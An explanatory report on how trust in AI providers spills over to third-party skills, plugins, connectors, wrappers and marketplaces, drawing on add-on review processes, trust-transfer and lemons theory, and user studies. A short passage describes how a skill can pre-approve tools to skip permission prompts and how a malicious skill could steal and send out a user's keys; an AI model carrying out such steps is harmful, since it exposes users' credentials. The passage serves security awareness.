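# Brand trust spillover: how trust in AI companies extends to unofficial skills, plugins, wrappers and marketplaces

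## What surrounds an AI assistant, and what counts as official

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests in ordinary language and, increasingly, carries out tasks on the user's computer. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini, are *providers*. An *add-on* is anything that extends or repackages an assistant. Many add-ons for these companies' products are made by people who don't work for any of the three.

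Brand trust spillover happens when a user's trust in a provider extends to an add-on the provider did not make or vouch for, as when someone installs a stranger's skill for Claude because Anthropic has a good reputation. To recognise it, you need to know what the provider made and what it vouched for, which is often hard to tell from the screen.

### The kinds of add-on

The simplest add-on is a shared prompt, a piece of text that one person writes and others paste into the chat. Anthropic advises users who keep pasting the same instructions to turn them into a *skill*, a folder whose one required file, SKILL.md, holds a name, a description and written instructions. The folder can also hold scripts and reference documents. Destefanis (2026) explains in *Authoring Agent Skills* that Anthropic introduced the format and then published it as an open specification, so several companies' agents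 (assistants that act through tools) can read the same folder. In July 2026, Yin, Li and colleagues crawled GitHub, the main site where programmers publish code, and found 56,804 public skills (*@Skills*, 2026).

An *MCP server* is a program that gives an assistant tools or data, such as access to a company's Slack messages or its database. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic created. In Claude, these servers appear as "connectors".

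A *plugin* bundles several such things into one installation. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, a plugin can contain skills, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at fixed points in a session). Other products use the word differently. Yin and colleagues describe one agent in which plugins contain skills, another in which plugins and skills are sibling categories, and a third in which a plugin is one of seven types of extension. OpenAI uses the word for a package of MCP tools, skills or both.

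A *custom GPT* is a version of ChatGPT that a user has set up with a name and instructions. Its builder can also add "actions", which connect it to outside services that the builder defines. OpenAI is phasing out custom GPTs. According to a help-page passage that a user copied into the forum thread *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), people with personal accounts can no longer create or publish GPTs, though existing ones still worked in August 2026. Pickaxe, a vendor with an interest in attracting GPT builders, reports that OpenAI directs them to plugins as the replacement.

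*Wrappers* are separate apps or sites that pass the user's requests to a provider's model through their own interface. Some have a close commercial tie to the provider. For example, Harvey, a legal AI company, builds on Claude, and The Next Web's *Anthropic launches marketplace for Claude-powered software* lists it among the companies whose products Anthropic's business customers can buy through Anthropic. Other wrappers have only a paid account for access to the model. Browser and code-editor extensions put an assistant into Chrome or an editor such as VS Code, and the provider may or may not have written them. They can also share add-ons with other programs. Anthropic explains that a plugin a user installs for all projects in Claude Code's VS Code extension also becomes available in the terminal and desktop versions on the same computer, because all three read the same settings files.

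### From an author's folder to a user's machine

Suppose an outside developer writes a skill that drafts release notes, which summarize the changes in a new version of a program (an example Destefanis also uses). The developer writes SKILL.md, adds a script that collects the recent changes, packs the folder into a plugin and puts it on GitHub.

To list the plugin in Anthropic's directory, the developer submits it through a web portal. Anthropic checks that the developer's GitHub account can write to the repository, which links the submission to an account but does not verify the developer's identity. The developer then answers questions about personal data and where the plugin sends it. A scan checks the newest version for security problems and violations of the directory's rules, and an Anthropic reviewer reads the version if the scan turns up certain findings. By default, a version that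 passes goes live only when a reviewer publishes it. Under another setting, which Anthropic controls, a reviewer publishes the first version and later ones go live once they pass the automatic checks.

The user's part is much shorter. In the Claude app, the user opens a menu, chooses the plugin and clicks "Add", according to Anthropic's *Browse skills, connectors, and plugins in one directory*. This adds the plugin to the user's account. The next time the user starts Claude Code in a terminal while signed in to that account, the program downloads the plugin in the background, so a click in a chat app puts someone else's scripts on the user's computer. A user who installs from the terminal instead sees a panel that lists the skills, hooks and servers the plugin will add. Anthropic notes that for a plugin from a custom marketplace, the panel may show only a message that the program will discover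 the components at installation.

Once the skill is in place, the model sees only its name and description at the start of each session, which take up about a hundred tokens (the word fragments that models process). When the user asks for release notes, the model reads and follows the full instructions. As Destefanis describes, it normally runs the bundled script without inspecting the code, which saves space because only the script's output enters the conversation.

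What the script can reach depends on where it runs. In the chat on claude.ai, Anthropic copies the folder into a sandbox, a closed environment separate from the user's computer. In Claude Code, the script runs on the user's machine. Pluto Security, a security company, says skills there have the same privileges as Claude Code, including access to the full local file system. Kapner (2026), in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, also lists environment variables, which are settings where programmers often keep passwords and access keys.

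Claude Code asks the user before it runs a script, but a skill's author can weaken that protection. One field in SKILL.md approves chosen tools in advance, so the model can use them without a prompt while the skill is active, and a special notation runs commands before the model sees any of the text. Anthropic tells users to review a project's skills before they trust the project, since a skill "can grant itself broad tool access". Users can add rules that block particular tools, and an administrator can switch off the embedded commands.

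An honest release-notes skill needs only the project's history. With a few extra lines, the same folder could collect the user's keys and send them to someone else. Anthropic's scan has a failure category for software that sends data to an undisclosed destination. The folder can also change after the user has read it. The developer adds a new version to the repository, the directory checks and publishes it, and the user's copy updates if automatic updates are on. Claude Code turns them on by default for Anthropic's official marketplace and off for Anthropic's community marketplace and marketplaces run by outsiders.

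### Five degrees of connection to the provider

The user got the release-notes skill from Anthropic's own directory, but Anthropic wrote none of it. Other add-ons have closer or looser ties to the provider.

The add-ons closest to an AI assistant are the ones its provider makes. For example, Anthropic wrote and publishes skill-creator, a skill that helps people write and test other skills. A user who trusts it because of Anthropic's name is trusting its maker, so there is no spillover.

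The next group is add-ons that others make and the provider reviews or selects. GitHub's plugin for Claude Code, for example, is in what Anthropic calls its official marketplace, which appears automatically when a user first starts the program and whose entries Anthropic picks at its own discretion. The underlying repository has one folder for Anthropic's own plugins and another for those of partners and the community, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code Plugins Directory*, but the web catalogue shows both kinds in one list. There Anthropic describes GitHub's entry, which has 319,381 installations, as the "Official GitHub MCP server". "Official" here means that the server is GitHub's own, whereas the marketplace is official because it is Anthropic's. For connectors, Anthropic has a more explicit label, "Verified", which means that its staff or systems tested the tools for quality and compatibility,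 though Anthropic notes that this "isn't a security audit". OpenAI has a comparable arrangement for outside companies' apps, which it began to accept for review in December 2025, according to its *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025).

A provider can also list an add-on without endorsing it. Sanction Scanner sells a service that checks names against sanctions lists, and its connector is in Anthropic's directory with the label "Community". In the announcement on its site, the company tells customers that such a listing is separate from the verified partner programme. Anthropic screens Community connectors but does not review them in depth, and Claude shows a reminder of this before the user connects one. Once the user connects it, the connector's tools have the same access as those of any other connector the user approves.

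Other add-ons circulate under the provider's name outside its own channels. The website claudemarketplaces.com has Claude in its address. Claude Code Marketplaces' *Long-form context* reports about 300,000 visitors a month and a catalogue of more than 21,000 skills, and states that the site is independent of Anthropic. Another of its pages, Claude Marketplaces' *anthropics/claude-plugins-official*, reproduces Anthropic's own catalogue with the tag "Official", so an unaffiliated site is applying the word. A single skill can also carry the name. For example, ClawHub's *Anthropic Connector Submit* is a guide to filling in Anthropic's submission form. ClawHub is the public marketplace for OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own computers. The same guide appears on another marketplace, skills.sh, under an outside author's account. Anthropic's format rules bar the words "anthropic"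 and "claude" from a skill's name, but Anthropic does not run these marketplaces.

The remaining degree reverses this arrangement, with an ordinary user supplying the content and the provider owning the address. People browse custom GPTs at chatgpt.com/gpts, and OpenAI tells builders that the name they choose appears at the top of the chat. Claude's counterpart is artifacts, pages that Claude generates and users can share from claude.ai. Kortix's *Anthropic Official Plugins* reproduces a plugin description in which Claude publishes a project's status page this way. A user who checks the address bar will see the provider's genuine domain, which doesn't show who wrote the content.

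### Who made it, who checked it, who answers for harm

People use "official" to answer any of these questions, and the answers often differ. GitHub made the GitHub plugin, while Anthropic selected it. An unknown developer made the release-notes skill, and Anthropic checked it with a scan and perhaps a reviewer. The check may also not cover what the user cares about. For example, testing whether a connector works reveals little about what its operator does with the data.

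Developers who list software in Anthropic's directories agree to cover Anthropic against claims that arise from it, but this agreement doesn't compensate users who lose money. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, as archived by ConductAtlas, people use third-party services and integrations at their own risk. So even if Anthropic listed and scanned a plugin, a user may be wrong to expect Anthropic to pay for damage it causes. Even when Anthropic wrote the add-on, it holds users responsible for the actions its services take based on their inputs.

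### Spillover and failing to notice a third party

Two people might ask the same custom GPT for tax advice, one believing that OpenAI wrote it and the other knowing that a stranger built it but assuming that OpenAI would not host a bad one. Both rely on OpenAI's name, but only the second is a case of spillover in the strict sense. A clear label with the builder's name could correct the first person's mistake, but it might not change the second person's trust, since that person already knows OpenAI didn't build it.

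This difference also determines what a study can prove. If researchers find that people trust a custom GPT, either belief may be the cause. To isolate spillover, they would have to tell participants who made the add-on, keep the maker the same, and vary only the provider's name. They would also have to rule out other reasons for trust, such as a high installation count or the maker's own reputation, since many users of the GitHub plugin presumably trust GitHub.

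Spillover is harder to define when a provider vouches for only some aspects of a product. A user who takes "Verified" to mean that Anthropic tested whether the connector works has understood the label. Spillover begins when users rely on the label for more than the provider checked, for instance by taking the checkmark as proof that the connector is secure. Providers give mixed guidance on how much to trust these products. In an FAQ, Anthropic called its Connectors Directory "a trusted place to discover quality MCP servers", while its page on labels advises users to connect only to developers they trust.

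Product design affects whether users notice that a third party is involved. OpenAI says that the first time someone uses an outside company's app in ChatGPT, ChatGPT prompts them to connect and indicates what data the app may receive. Claude can recommend connectors during a conversation when they suit the task, and Anthropic makes every entry in the directory eligible, including Community ones. Such a recommendation could lead users to believe that the connector is part of Claude or that Anthropic vouches for it.

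Neither belief makes an add-on dangerous. The guide to Anthropic's submission form carries Anthropic's name and only explains the form. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a malicious OpenClaw skill that posed as a "Yahoo Finance" tool and had no AI provider's name in its title. It was one of hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills that VirusTotal's scanner found.

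## Theory: why trust in a company passes to things it did not make

A user who finds an unknown developer's skill in Anthropic's directory is much like a web shopper of the early 2000s who followed a link from a familiar site to an unfamiliar one. Researchers in marketing and information systems studied that shopper, psychologists studied when a familiar name is a good clue, and economists studied what happens to a market when sellers know more than buyers. Almost all of this work predates AI assistants, so it offers predictions about add-ons rather than findings.

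### Trust that travels along a link

*An Experimental Examination of the Effects of the Nature and Direction* of web links (Stewart and Zhang, 2002) defines trust transfer as basing initial trust in an unknown party on that party's relationship with someone already trusted. Transfer depends on people seeing the two organisations as a group. They then form an impression quickly and interpret later information to fit it, so a good opinion of one organisation extends to the other. Psychologists call the degree to which separate things look like a single group *entitativity*. Stewart measured it by how similar two companies seemed and how much they seemed to interact.

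*Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web* (Stewart, 2003) reports an experiment in which a link from one site to another strengthened people's impression that the two companies did business together and were alike. Both impressions raised trust in the linked site. Stewart and Zhang then varied the kind of link. Their participants shopped for a laptop using a computing magazine's site, which people trusted, and the site of a vendor they had never heard of. A logo labelled "partner" or "advertiser" linked one site to the other, and a control group saw no link.

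In a pretest with 114 people, those who saw any link rated the companies' interaction 7.59 points higher than those who saw none. The partner label added only 1.80 points over the advertiser label. People who perceived more interaction trusted the vendor more, while perceived similarity had no measurable effect. A pretest is weak evidence, but it suggests that people react much more to the existence of a link than to how it is labeled.

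For add-ons, a listing in the provider's directory serves as the link. The theory therefore predicts that a skill gains trust by appearing in Claude's own menu, and that a "Community" label removes only part of that trust. Appearing in a list may also affect trust. *Links Are Everywhere* (Stewart and Malaga, 2003) considers links that appear in groups, which are closer to a marketplace page than a single logo is.

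Stewart and Zhang also considered links from an unknown site to a trusted one, and set out two competing predictions. If trust always passes from the better-known party to the lesser-known one, an outsider can gain trust just by linking to Anthropic. If the party people meet first shapes their view of the other, someone who first meets a shabby "Claude" site may think less of Anthropic. The pretest did not show which prediction is right.

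### Brand extension and fit

Marketing researchers have written extensively about *brand extensions*, new products that a company sells under an established name. Stone's *Looking to Introduce a New Brand Extension?* summarises a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Peng, Bijmolt, Völckner and Zhao. The meta-analysis covers 2,134 effect sizes from research between 1990 and 2020, according to the University of Cologne's *New Publication in the Journal of Marketing*.

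Peng and colleagues studied parent brand equity, roughly the strength of the original name in customers' minds, and fit, meaning how well the new product suits that name. When equity improves, the probability of a more positive response to the new product is 60.6%. For fit, it is 61.4%. Both effects are real but modest, since 50% would mean no effect. Each strengthens the other's effect, and a strong brand helps a little even when the fit is poor.

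Most add-ons fit an AI assistant well, because people write them to extend it. A skill that drafts release notes in Claude looks like something Anthropic could have made. The theory predicts more spillover for that skill than for a cryptocurrency wallet with Claude's name on it, though even the wallet would gain some trust.

A marketplace complicates this because users compare many similar add-ons. *Call back the jury* (2013) reports that when brand extensions compete, their fit with the parent brand and the parent brand's quality matter less than how familiar their names are relative to competing names, especially when people have to choose one. Anthropic's name should therefore help a release-note skill a good deal if only one of ten such skills carries it, but the advantage should mostly vanish if all ten do.

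Bad extensions can also hurt the parent brand. *Parent brand susceptibility to negative feedback effects from brand extensions* (Milberg, Cuneo Zuñiga and colleagues, 2023) pooled the experiments on this and found that the damage depends on the extension's fit and on whether people hear good or bad things about it. The parent brand's quality made no clear difference, so a good reputation may not protect an AI company. Features of the study designs also changed the results, which suggests that the laboratory setting produces part of the effect. These findings may not carry over fully to unofficial skills, because a brand extension is the company's own product. Someone who knows that a stranger wrote a skill may blame the provider less, or may blame it for listing the skill.

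### A familiar name as a shortcut

Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002), in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, asked about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more people. About two thirds of the Americans correctly chose San Diego. All the Germans did, although they knew much less about both cities. Every German had heard of San Diego, but about half had not heard of San Antonio, so they picked the name they knew.

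The shortcut works when recognition is linked to the quality in question. Large cities, for example, appear in the news more often, so people are more likely to have heard of them. Goldstein and Gigerenzer measure the strength of this link as R/(R + W), counting only the pairs in which a person recognises one item and not the other. R is the number of these pairs in which the recognised item is the right answer, and W is the number in which it is the wrong one. A score of one half means that choosing the recognised item is no better than tossing a coin.

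A company's name on its own product can score well on this measure, since good products help make a brand familiar. That reasoning doesn't apply to other people's add-ons, because anyone can type "Claude" into a title on a marketplace that Anthropic doesn't run. If careful and careless authors do so equally often, the score falls to about one half, the same as guessing. If careless or malicious authors do it more often, choosing the familiar name is worse than guessing.

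*I like what I know* (Oeusoonthornwattana and Shanks, 2010) describes a classic test by Hoyer and Brown, in which people chose among three jars of peanut butter and tasted what they chose. Those who knew one of the brands tended to keep choosing it, even when they had tasted better peanut butter from an unknown brand. Oeusoonthornwattana and Shanks taught students good or bad facts about famous brands, for example that an animal-rights group had criticised Mars for funding animal tests, and had them choose between famous and obscure products. Fame had a strong effect on the students' choices, but the facts still changed them. A warning could therefore offset part of the trust people place in a provider's name, if users see the warning and take it in. Experiments on badges test directly whether they do.

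### What a mistaken belief costs

The harm from spillover depends on how wrong the user is and on how dangerous unchecked add-ons are. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose an add-on has a 0.1% chance of doing serious harm if the provider has reviewed it and a 5% chance if nobody has. A user sees the provider's name and thinks a review is 90% likely, but it is only 10% likely. The user's estimate of the risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%, and the actual risk is 0.1 × 0.1% + 0.9 × 5% = 4.51%. Serious harm would cost the user $2,000, and the add-on saves time worth $30.

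| Invented example | What the user believes | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the provider reviewed the add-on | 90% | 10% |
| Risk of harm per install | 0.59% | 4.51% |
| Expected loss per install | $11.80 | $90.20 |
| Benefit minus expected loss | $18.20 | –$60.20 |
| Chance of at least one harmful add-on in ten installs | about 6% | about 37% |

The last row assumes that the ten add-ons are independent of one another. With a $30 benefit and a $2,000 loss, installing is worthwhile whenever the risk is below 1.5%, and the user's estimate is well below that. The user's reasoning is sound but overestimates the chance of review. A user who put that chance below about 71% would decline to install.

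The example also shows why evidence of spillover is not by itself evidence of harm. If the user has the same mistaken belief but unreviewed add-ons are harmful only 1% of the time, the actual risk is 0.91% and installing is worthwhile. The user still misjudges the risk because of spillover, but makes the right decision.

### Hidden quality and the market for lemons

So far the number of harmful add-ons has been a given. The economics of hidden quality suggests that misplaced trust can increase it.

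*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses the example of second-hand cars, where sellers know a car's quality and buyers don't. In one version, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners will sell at any price at or above their car's quality, and buyers value each car at one and a half times its quality. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality up to 1 will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and buyers will pay only 0.75. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners of the better remaining cars then withdraw them. At any price, the average car on sale is worth at most three quarters of that price to a buyer, so nobody trades, even though every car is worth more to buyers than to its owner.

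Most add-ons are free, but users trust them with access to their files and accounts. Users who can't tell a carefully made skill from a carelessly made one will trust both about equally. A developer who spends a week on security then gets no more installations than one who spends an afternoon, and has little reason to keep spending the extra time.

Akerlof lists several institutions that counter uncertainty about quality, including guarantees, licences and brand names. A brand name suggests quality and lets customers retaliate by buying less if the product disappoints them. Companies put old names on new products for the same reason. This remedy depends on the company behind the name being answerable for the product. When an outsider's skill carries Anthropic's name, a disappointed user may punish Anthropic while the skill's author opens another account. This harms the provider and honest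 developers whose skills look the same, so the provider has a selfish reason to control who uses its name.

### Who has most to gain from a seal

A provider could respond by giving good add-ons a badge, but whether the badge helps depends on who gets it. GitHub gains relatively little from Anthropic's reputation because it has its own. An unknown author gains much more, and an author with something to hide gains the most, since users who looked closely would stay away. Economists call this *adverse selection*, where the people most eager to take an offer are the ones the offerer should least want to accept. Honest newcomers also need borrowed trust, so using a provider's name doesn't prove bad intent.

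*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) applies Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, to the seals that certify websites. The rule implies that a seal should raise a buyer's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Edelman tested whether this held for TRUSTe, then the best-known company certifying websites' privacy practices.

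The test covered about half a million of the most popular websites. Edelman judged them using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically and had Edelman on its advisory board. SiteAdvisor entered a different email address in each web form and counted the messages each address received. It also installed the sites' downloadable programs on separate virtual computers and scanned them for spyware.

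Of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal, 50 (5.4%) failed, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. TRUSTe had certified about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so the seal was weak evidence that a site was untrustworthy. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for traffic and type of site, and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail.

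TRUSTe (2006) disputed the finding when an early version circulated, replying that on average 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's result, because a site can fix its privacy policy and still send hundreds of emails. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for spam and spyware, which TRUSTe's rules did not restrict. Edelman answers that users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. Users could misread Anthropic's "Verified" label in the same way.

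BBBOnLine, a stricter scheme, did better. Its privacy seal required a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and three of its 287 certified sites in the sample failed. With so few failures, the advantage was not statistically significant and does not prove that the seal marked out safer sites. The scheme was also slow and small, and it later closed to new applicants.

Edelman suggests that sites keep paying for a seal that means little because many users learn slowly. A certifier starts with reputable members, and later members profit from the reputation those first members earned. TRUSTe's list fits this explanation. By SiteAdvisor's later measure, none of its 28 certified sites in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 sites in January 2006, though the comparison assumes that sites had not changed their behaviour. TRUSTe also had little reason to be strict, since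 the sites it judged paid it up to $7,999 a year.

### Agents that advertise themselves

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies Akerlof's argument to AI agents that hire one another. An MCP server lists each tool with a name, a description and the format of its inputs, but the listing has no field for how often the tool gives a correct result. A reliable agent and an unreliable one can therefore publish identical descriptions.

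Mittal proves that developers' descriptions of their agents can't separate reliable agents from unreliable ones. If one description earned more trust than another, every developer would use it, since changing the words costs nothing. All agents then receive the same average level of trust, and no developer recovers the cost of making an agent reliable.

A test or credential can let users tell reliable agents from unreliable ones again if faking it costs enough. Let *g* be what a developer gains by passing off an unreliable agent as reliable, and let *c* be the extra cost of obtaining the credential for an agent that lacks the ability. If honest developers get the credential free, it separates the two types when *c* is greater than *g*. If honest developers must also pay, they will get it only if their cost is no more than *g*, and the faker's total cost must still exceed *g*.

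Mittal illustrates the proof with a simulation, averaged over 24 runs, in which reliable agents succeed 92% of the time and unreliable ones 55%. Half the developers initially invest in reliability. When users accept descriptions without checking them, that share falls to nearly zero within a few rounds. When faking the credential costs one and a half times the gain, the share settles at 58%, almost exactly as the proof predicts. The simulation uses no language model, and Mittal reports no measurements from any working marketplace. The results confirm that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but they do not show how large *c* and *g* are in practice.

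The condition is still useful for judging a provider's checks. Anthropic tests whether a developer's GitHub account can write to the repository, but a dishonest developer can pass this test as easily as an honest one, so it isn't enough to distinguish them. A security scan is harder for the dishonest developer to pass, because that developer has to hide something from it. Mittal adds that a reputation gives developers more to lose by cheating only if identities last, and a developer who can return under a new account loses little by being caught. Mittal's agents also only overstate their competence. Someone who writes a skill to steal access keys may gain far more than extra installations, so the check would have to be correspondingly harder for that author to defeat.

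## Interviews and surveys: what users believe the provider has vouched for

Theory predicts that users will trust a third-party add-on more if it is listed in a provider's store. Whether they do depends partly on what they think the provider has done: hosted the add-on, inspected it or guaranteed it. A few researchers have asked users about this, and the most detailed answers concern custom GPTs.

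Ma, Maidhof and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Perceptions of Custom GPTs by Users and Creators*, interviewed 23 people in June and July 2024, for 69 minutes on average. They recruited through OpenAI's forum, Reddit, LinkedIn and the paid-study site Prolific, and by writing to 300 GPT creators. Nine participants made GPTs for the public, eight had tried making at least one, and six had never made one. All had passed a short test of basic knowledge about GPTs and knew more than the average ChatGPT user, so their misunderstandings are probably more common outside the group.

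### Who receives the data

Participants described where they thought their data went in three kinds of GPT: basic ones, action-based ones (which call outside services), and ones that also prompt the user to log in to such a service.

For basic GPTs, thirteen people said that only OpenAI collected their data. They were right about the builder, who sees only the number of conversations and the overall rating. Seven others thought the builder could collect their conversations, and three thought partner companies received data. Eleven of the thirteen had made GPTs themselves, and only two of the six people who had never made one gave that answer. The belief seems to come mostly from knowing the product, though trust in OpenAI also played a part. One creator with more than ten GPTs said, "There's no security problem because it's only OpenAI who is collecting data."

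That is trust in how OpenAI handles data it holds, so it isn't spillover. The seven who suspected the builder made the opposite mistake, because they distrusted a stranger over something he or she could not do.

Builders of action-based GPTs may be able to send conversations to outside services, so it would be wrong to believe that only OpenAI collects data from these GPTs. Most participants recognized this. Twelve said that third parties collected data in this case, including nine of the thirteen who had earlier named only OpenAI. They were less sure what the third parties received. A doctoral researcher assumed that a scholarly GPT would pass on only an article's title and summary, even if the user had also typed in a name. But the builder's configuration determines what leaves OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI does not check the outside services' privacy or security practices.

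Ten participants thought nobody could access their account details when they logged in to a service through a GPT. Three feared that builders or outside companies could see their passwords. Many felt OpenAI should take full responsibility for login information, though one creator, an IT expert, noted that the login is safe only if the developer has set it up correctly.

### Expecting protection and asking for it

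Ma and colleagues conclude that users and creators both trusted OpenAI to protect privacy across custom GPTs, beyond what its policies promise. Those policies make users responsible for the privacy and security of requests to outside services. Six participants who had made GPTs said protecting users was OpenAI's job. One, whose most popular GPT had more than 600 conversations, called their GPTs "just a freebie" and would feel responsible only if the GPTs made money. If builders leave privacy to OpenAI and OpenAI leaves it to users, a user who trusts either may be relying on checks that don't happen.

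However, some of these statements describe what OpenAI ought to do, which doesn't show that the speaker believes OpenAI does it. A creator who complained that there was no good way to report malicious GPTs suggested an "OpenAI verified badge", which implies they knew there wasn't one. The creator wanted the badge to show that developers are who they say they are, or that they meet a certain level of security. These are different assurances, because a GPT from a developer with a verified identity could still send its users' data anywhere.

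The clearest description of spillover in the interviews comes from the creator who saw no security problem in basic GPTs. Discussing GPTs that lead users to a builder's own service, this participant said that the store "might make some people feel more comfortable trusting", and that users then accept the outside service's terms without considering who is collecting their data. This account is plausible and fits Stewart's theory of trust transfer. But it is one creator's guess about other people, and the same creator thought the GPT store was full of spam and scams.

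### Known makers and unknown ones

The same interviews provide the strongest evidence against complete spillover. Seventeen of the 23 participants said they put more trust in GPTs made by OpenAI or by services they already knew, such as the research paper search tool Consensus, and they were warier of unknown builders. If OpenAI's name made them trust everything in its store equally, they would hardly care who built each GPT.

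But a user who trusts OpenAI's own GPTs most can still trust a stranger's GPT more than the same tool on an unknown website. Ma and colleagues did not ask participants to make that comparison, so the interviews can show that spillover was partial but not how large it was.

Participants also used cues from the store. A student looked through the featured GPTs, searched by keyword and chose those with at least 1,000 conversations. Two people checked YouTube or Twitter for reviews. Five watched what a GPT tried to do, and one of them described closing a GPT that asked for an external website during a simple task. Users who follow the featured list rely on OpenAI's choice of what to display. That choice is closer to an endorsement than hosting alone is, but it isn't a security review.

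*Beyond the Protocol* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports similar findings from interviews about MCP servers. The 20 participants, mostly students, researchers and developers, used an imitation marketplace with 13 servers, four of them malicious. Afterwards, 80% said that platforms should act as security gatekeepers. At least 14 said that star ratings, verified icons and a platform's security assurances could raise their trust and make them less watchful.

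This is the most direct admission that a marketplace's appearance affects trust in what it lists. The imitation marketplace was modelled on independent sites such as Smithery and Glama, so participants were describing trust in a marketplace, not in Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic runs Claude's own directory, which might make the effect stronger, but Song and colleagues did not test that.

A provider's name can also put people off. *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025) compares how people understood ChatGPT connected to Expedia, a travel company, and Google's Gemini working with Google's own services. Participants had fewer concerns about the pairing with an outside company. They consistently saw ChatGPT as an agent that put them in touch with Expedia, but their ideas about Gemini varied more. One participant assumed that Google was storing users' data.

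The study offers two reasons for the difference: ChatGPT's visual design gave more clues about who was involved, and participants were familiar with third-party plugins. Because the comparison changes both the provider and the type of service, it can't separate opinions of Google from opinions of first-party products. Still, it shows that people may worry more when one large company does everything, and that some designs make an outside company easy to notice.

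### How much trust a provider has to lend

Trust can spill over only if users already trust the provider's brand. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, measured that trust among 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Zou, who works at the company Profound, recruited them through Prolific in June 2026 and weighted their answers to match the age and education of AI users.

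Among people who knew of ChatGPT but didn't use it, 54% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants. The figure was 60% for Gemini and 41% for Claude. Zou suggests that ChatGPT and Gemini benefit from the fame of OpenAI and Google, but did not test this.

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because a ranking forces people to put something in the top three. The survey covered eight assistants, so random ranking would put each one there 37.5% of the time. The average respondent had heard of about six, and if people ranked only those, chance alone would give 50%. The groups are also small for the best-known products. By the survey's figures, only about 260 respondents knew ChatGPT but hadn't used it in the past month, and some of them may have used it earlier.

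Trust was higher among users than non-users. Claude had the largest gap of any assistant, with 76% of users trusting it compared with 41% of non-users. About 78% of users trusted ChatGPT, 24 points higher than among non-users. Zou writes that the market leaders' reputations roughly match or exceed their users' experience, which is hard to reconcile with a 24-point gap. Zou cautions that using an assistant may raise trust in it, or that people who already trust it may be more likely to use it.

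Which group's rating is relevant depends on the add-on. Someone who installs a skill in Claude Code already uses Claude, so the higher figure applies. Someone who finds a wrapper app or an unofficial "Claude" site through a search engine may never have used the real product and may know it only by reputation. Zou's respondents in both groups rated the assistants themselves, and nobody asked whether they would trust third-party plugins as much.

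About 60% of Zou's respondents did not know whether their assistant trains on their conversations. People who don't know how a provider handles their own chats are unlikely to know how thoroughly it checks third-party connectors.

### A university's name on OpenAI's model

A wrapper puts another name on the provider's model, so researchers can see whether the name changes how people judge the same technology. For *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 526 students and employees of a German university that had launched its own chatbot, from March to May 2025. The chatbot carries the university's name, logo and colours, but by default it sends requests to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that Microsoft hosts in a Swedish data centre. ChatGPT also ran on GPT-4o during the survey.

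The main comparison covers the 116 people who used both systems at least once a month and rated each from 1 to 5. The effect size, *d*, is the average gap between a person's two ratings divided by the standard deviation of those gaps. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Average rating | University chatbot | ChatGPT | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 3.60 | 3.08 | 0.73 |
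| Privacy concerns | 2.38 | 3.61 | –1.15 |
| False statements noticed | 3.23 | 3.85 | –0.72 |
| Caution about false statements | 4.18 | 4.13 | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Usefulness | 4.01 | 3.98 | 0.04 (not significant) |

People trusted the university's chatbot more than ChatGPT, worried less about privacy and reported noticing fewer false statements. To check that last impression, Hannig and colleagues gave both systems 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The university's chatbot answered 25 wrongly and ChatGPT 19. The difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the users' impression that the university's chatbot was better. On a much larger test of spotting false statements, the university's chatbot did slightly better, with 71.9% accuracy against 70.1%.

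The lower privacy concern is at least partly justified. The university kept chats out of model training, processed data within the EU and limited access to its internal network. Some users may still have misunderstood who ran the models. In a five-question knowledge test, which included the false statement that the university had trained some of the models, 21.6% got every question right and 14.7% got none right.

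People who trusted the university more also trusted both systems more, but the gap in trust between the two systems hardly changed. This counts against the idea that the extra trust in the university's chatbot came from the university's name, because the gap should then have been larger for these people. Hannig and colleagues suggest that some people are more trusting in general. With 116 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect.

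ChatGPT also showed a warning about mistakes beneath the box where users type, while the university put its warning only on the login page. People used the university's chatbot almost entirely for study and work, but used ChatGPT for private matters as well. When Hannig and colleagues compared the 70 people who used only the university's chatbot with the 217 who used only ChatGPT, the difference in trust disappeared, but the differences in privacy concerns and noticed errors remained.

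The study therefore supports only the conclusion that people who know both products can judge a wrapper quite differently from the provider's own app, even when both use the same model. The wrapper's brand is one possible reason. This is not a case of brand trust spillover from OpenAI, because OpenAI's name was on the less trusted product. A company that puts OpenAI's or Anthropic's name on its wrapper expects the name to increase trust, and no comparable survey has tested whether it does.

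### The missing survey of people who install add-ons

No published survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover who users think made or checked the skills, plugins or MCP servers they install. The closest studies cover other questions.

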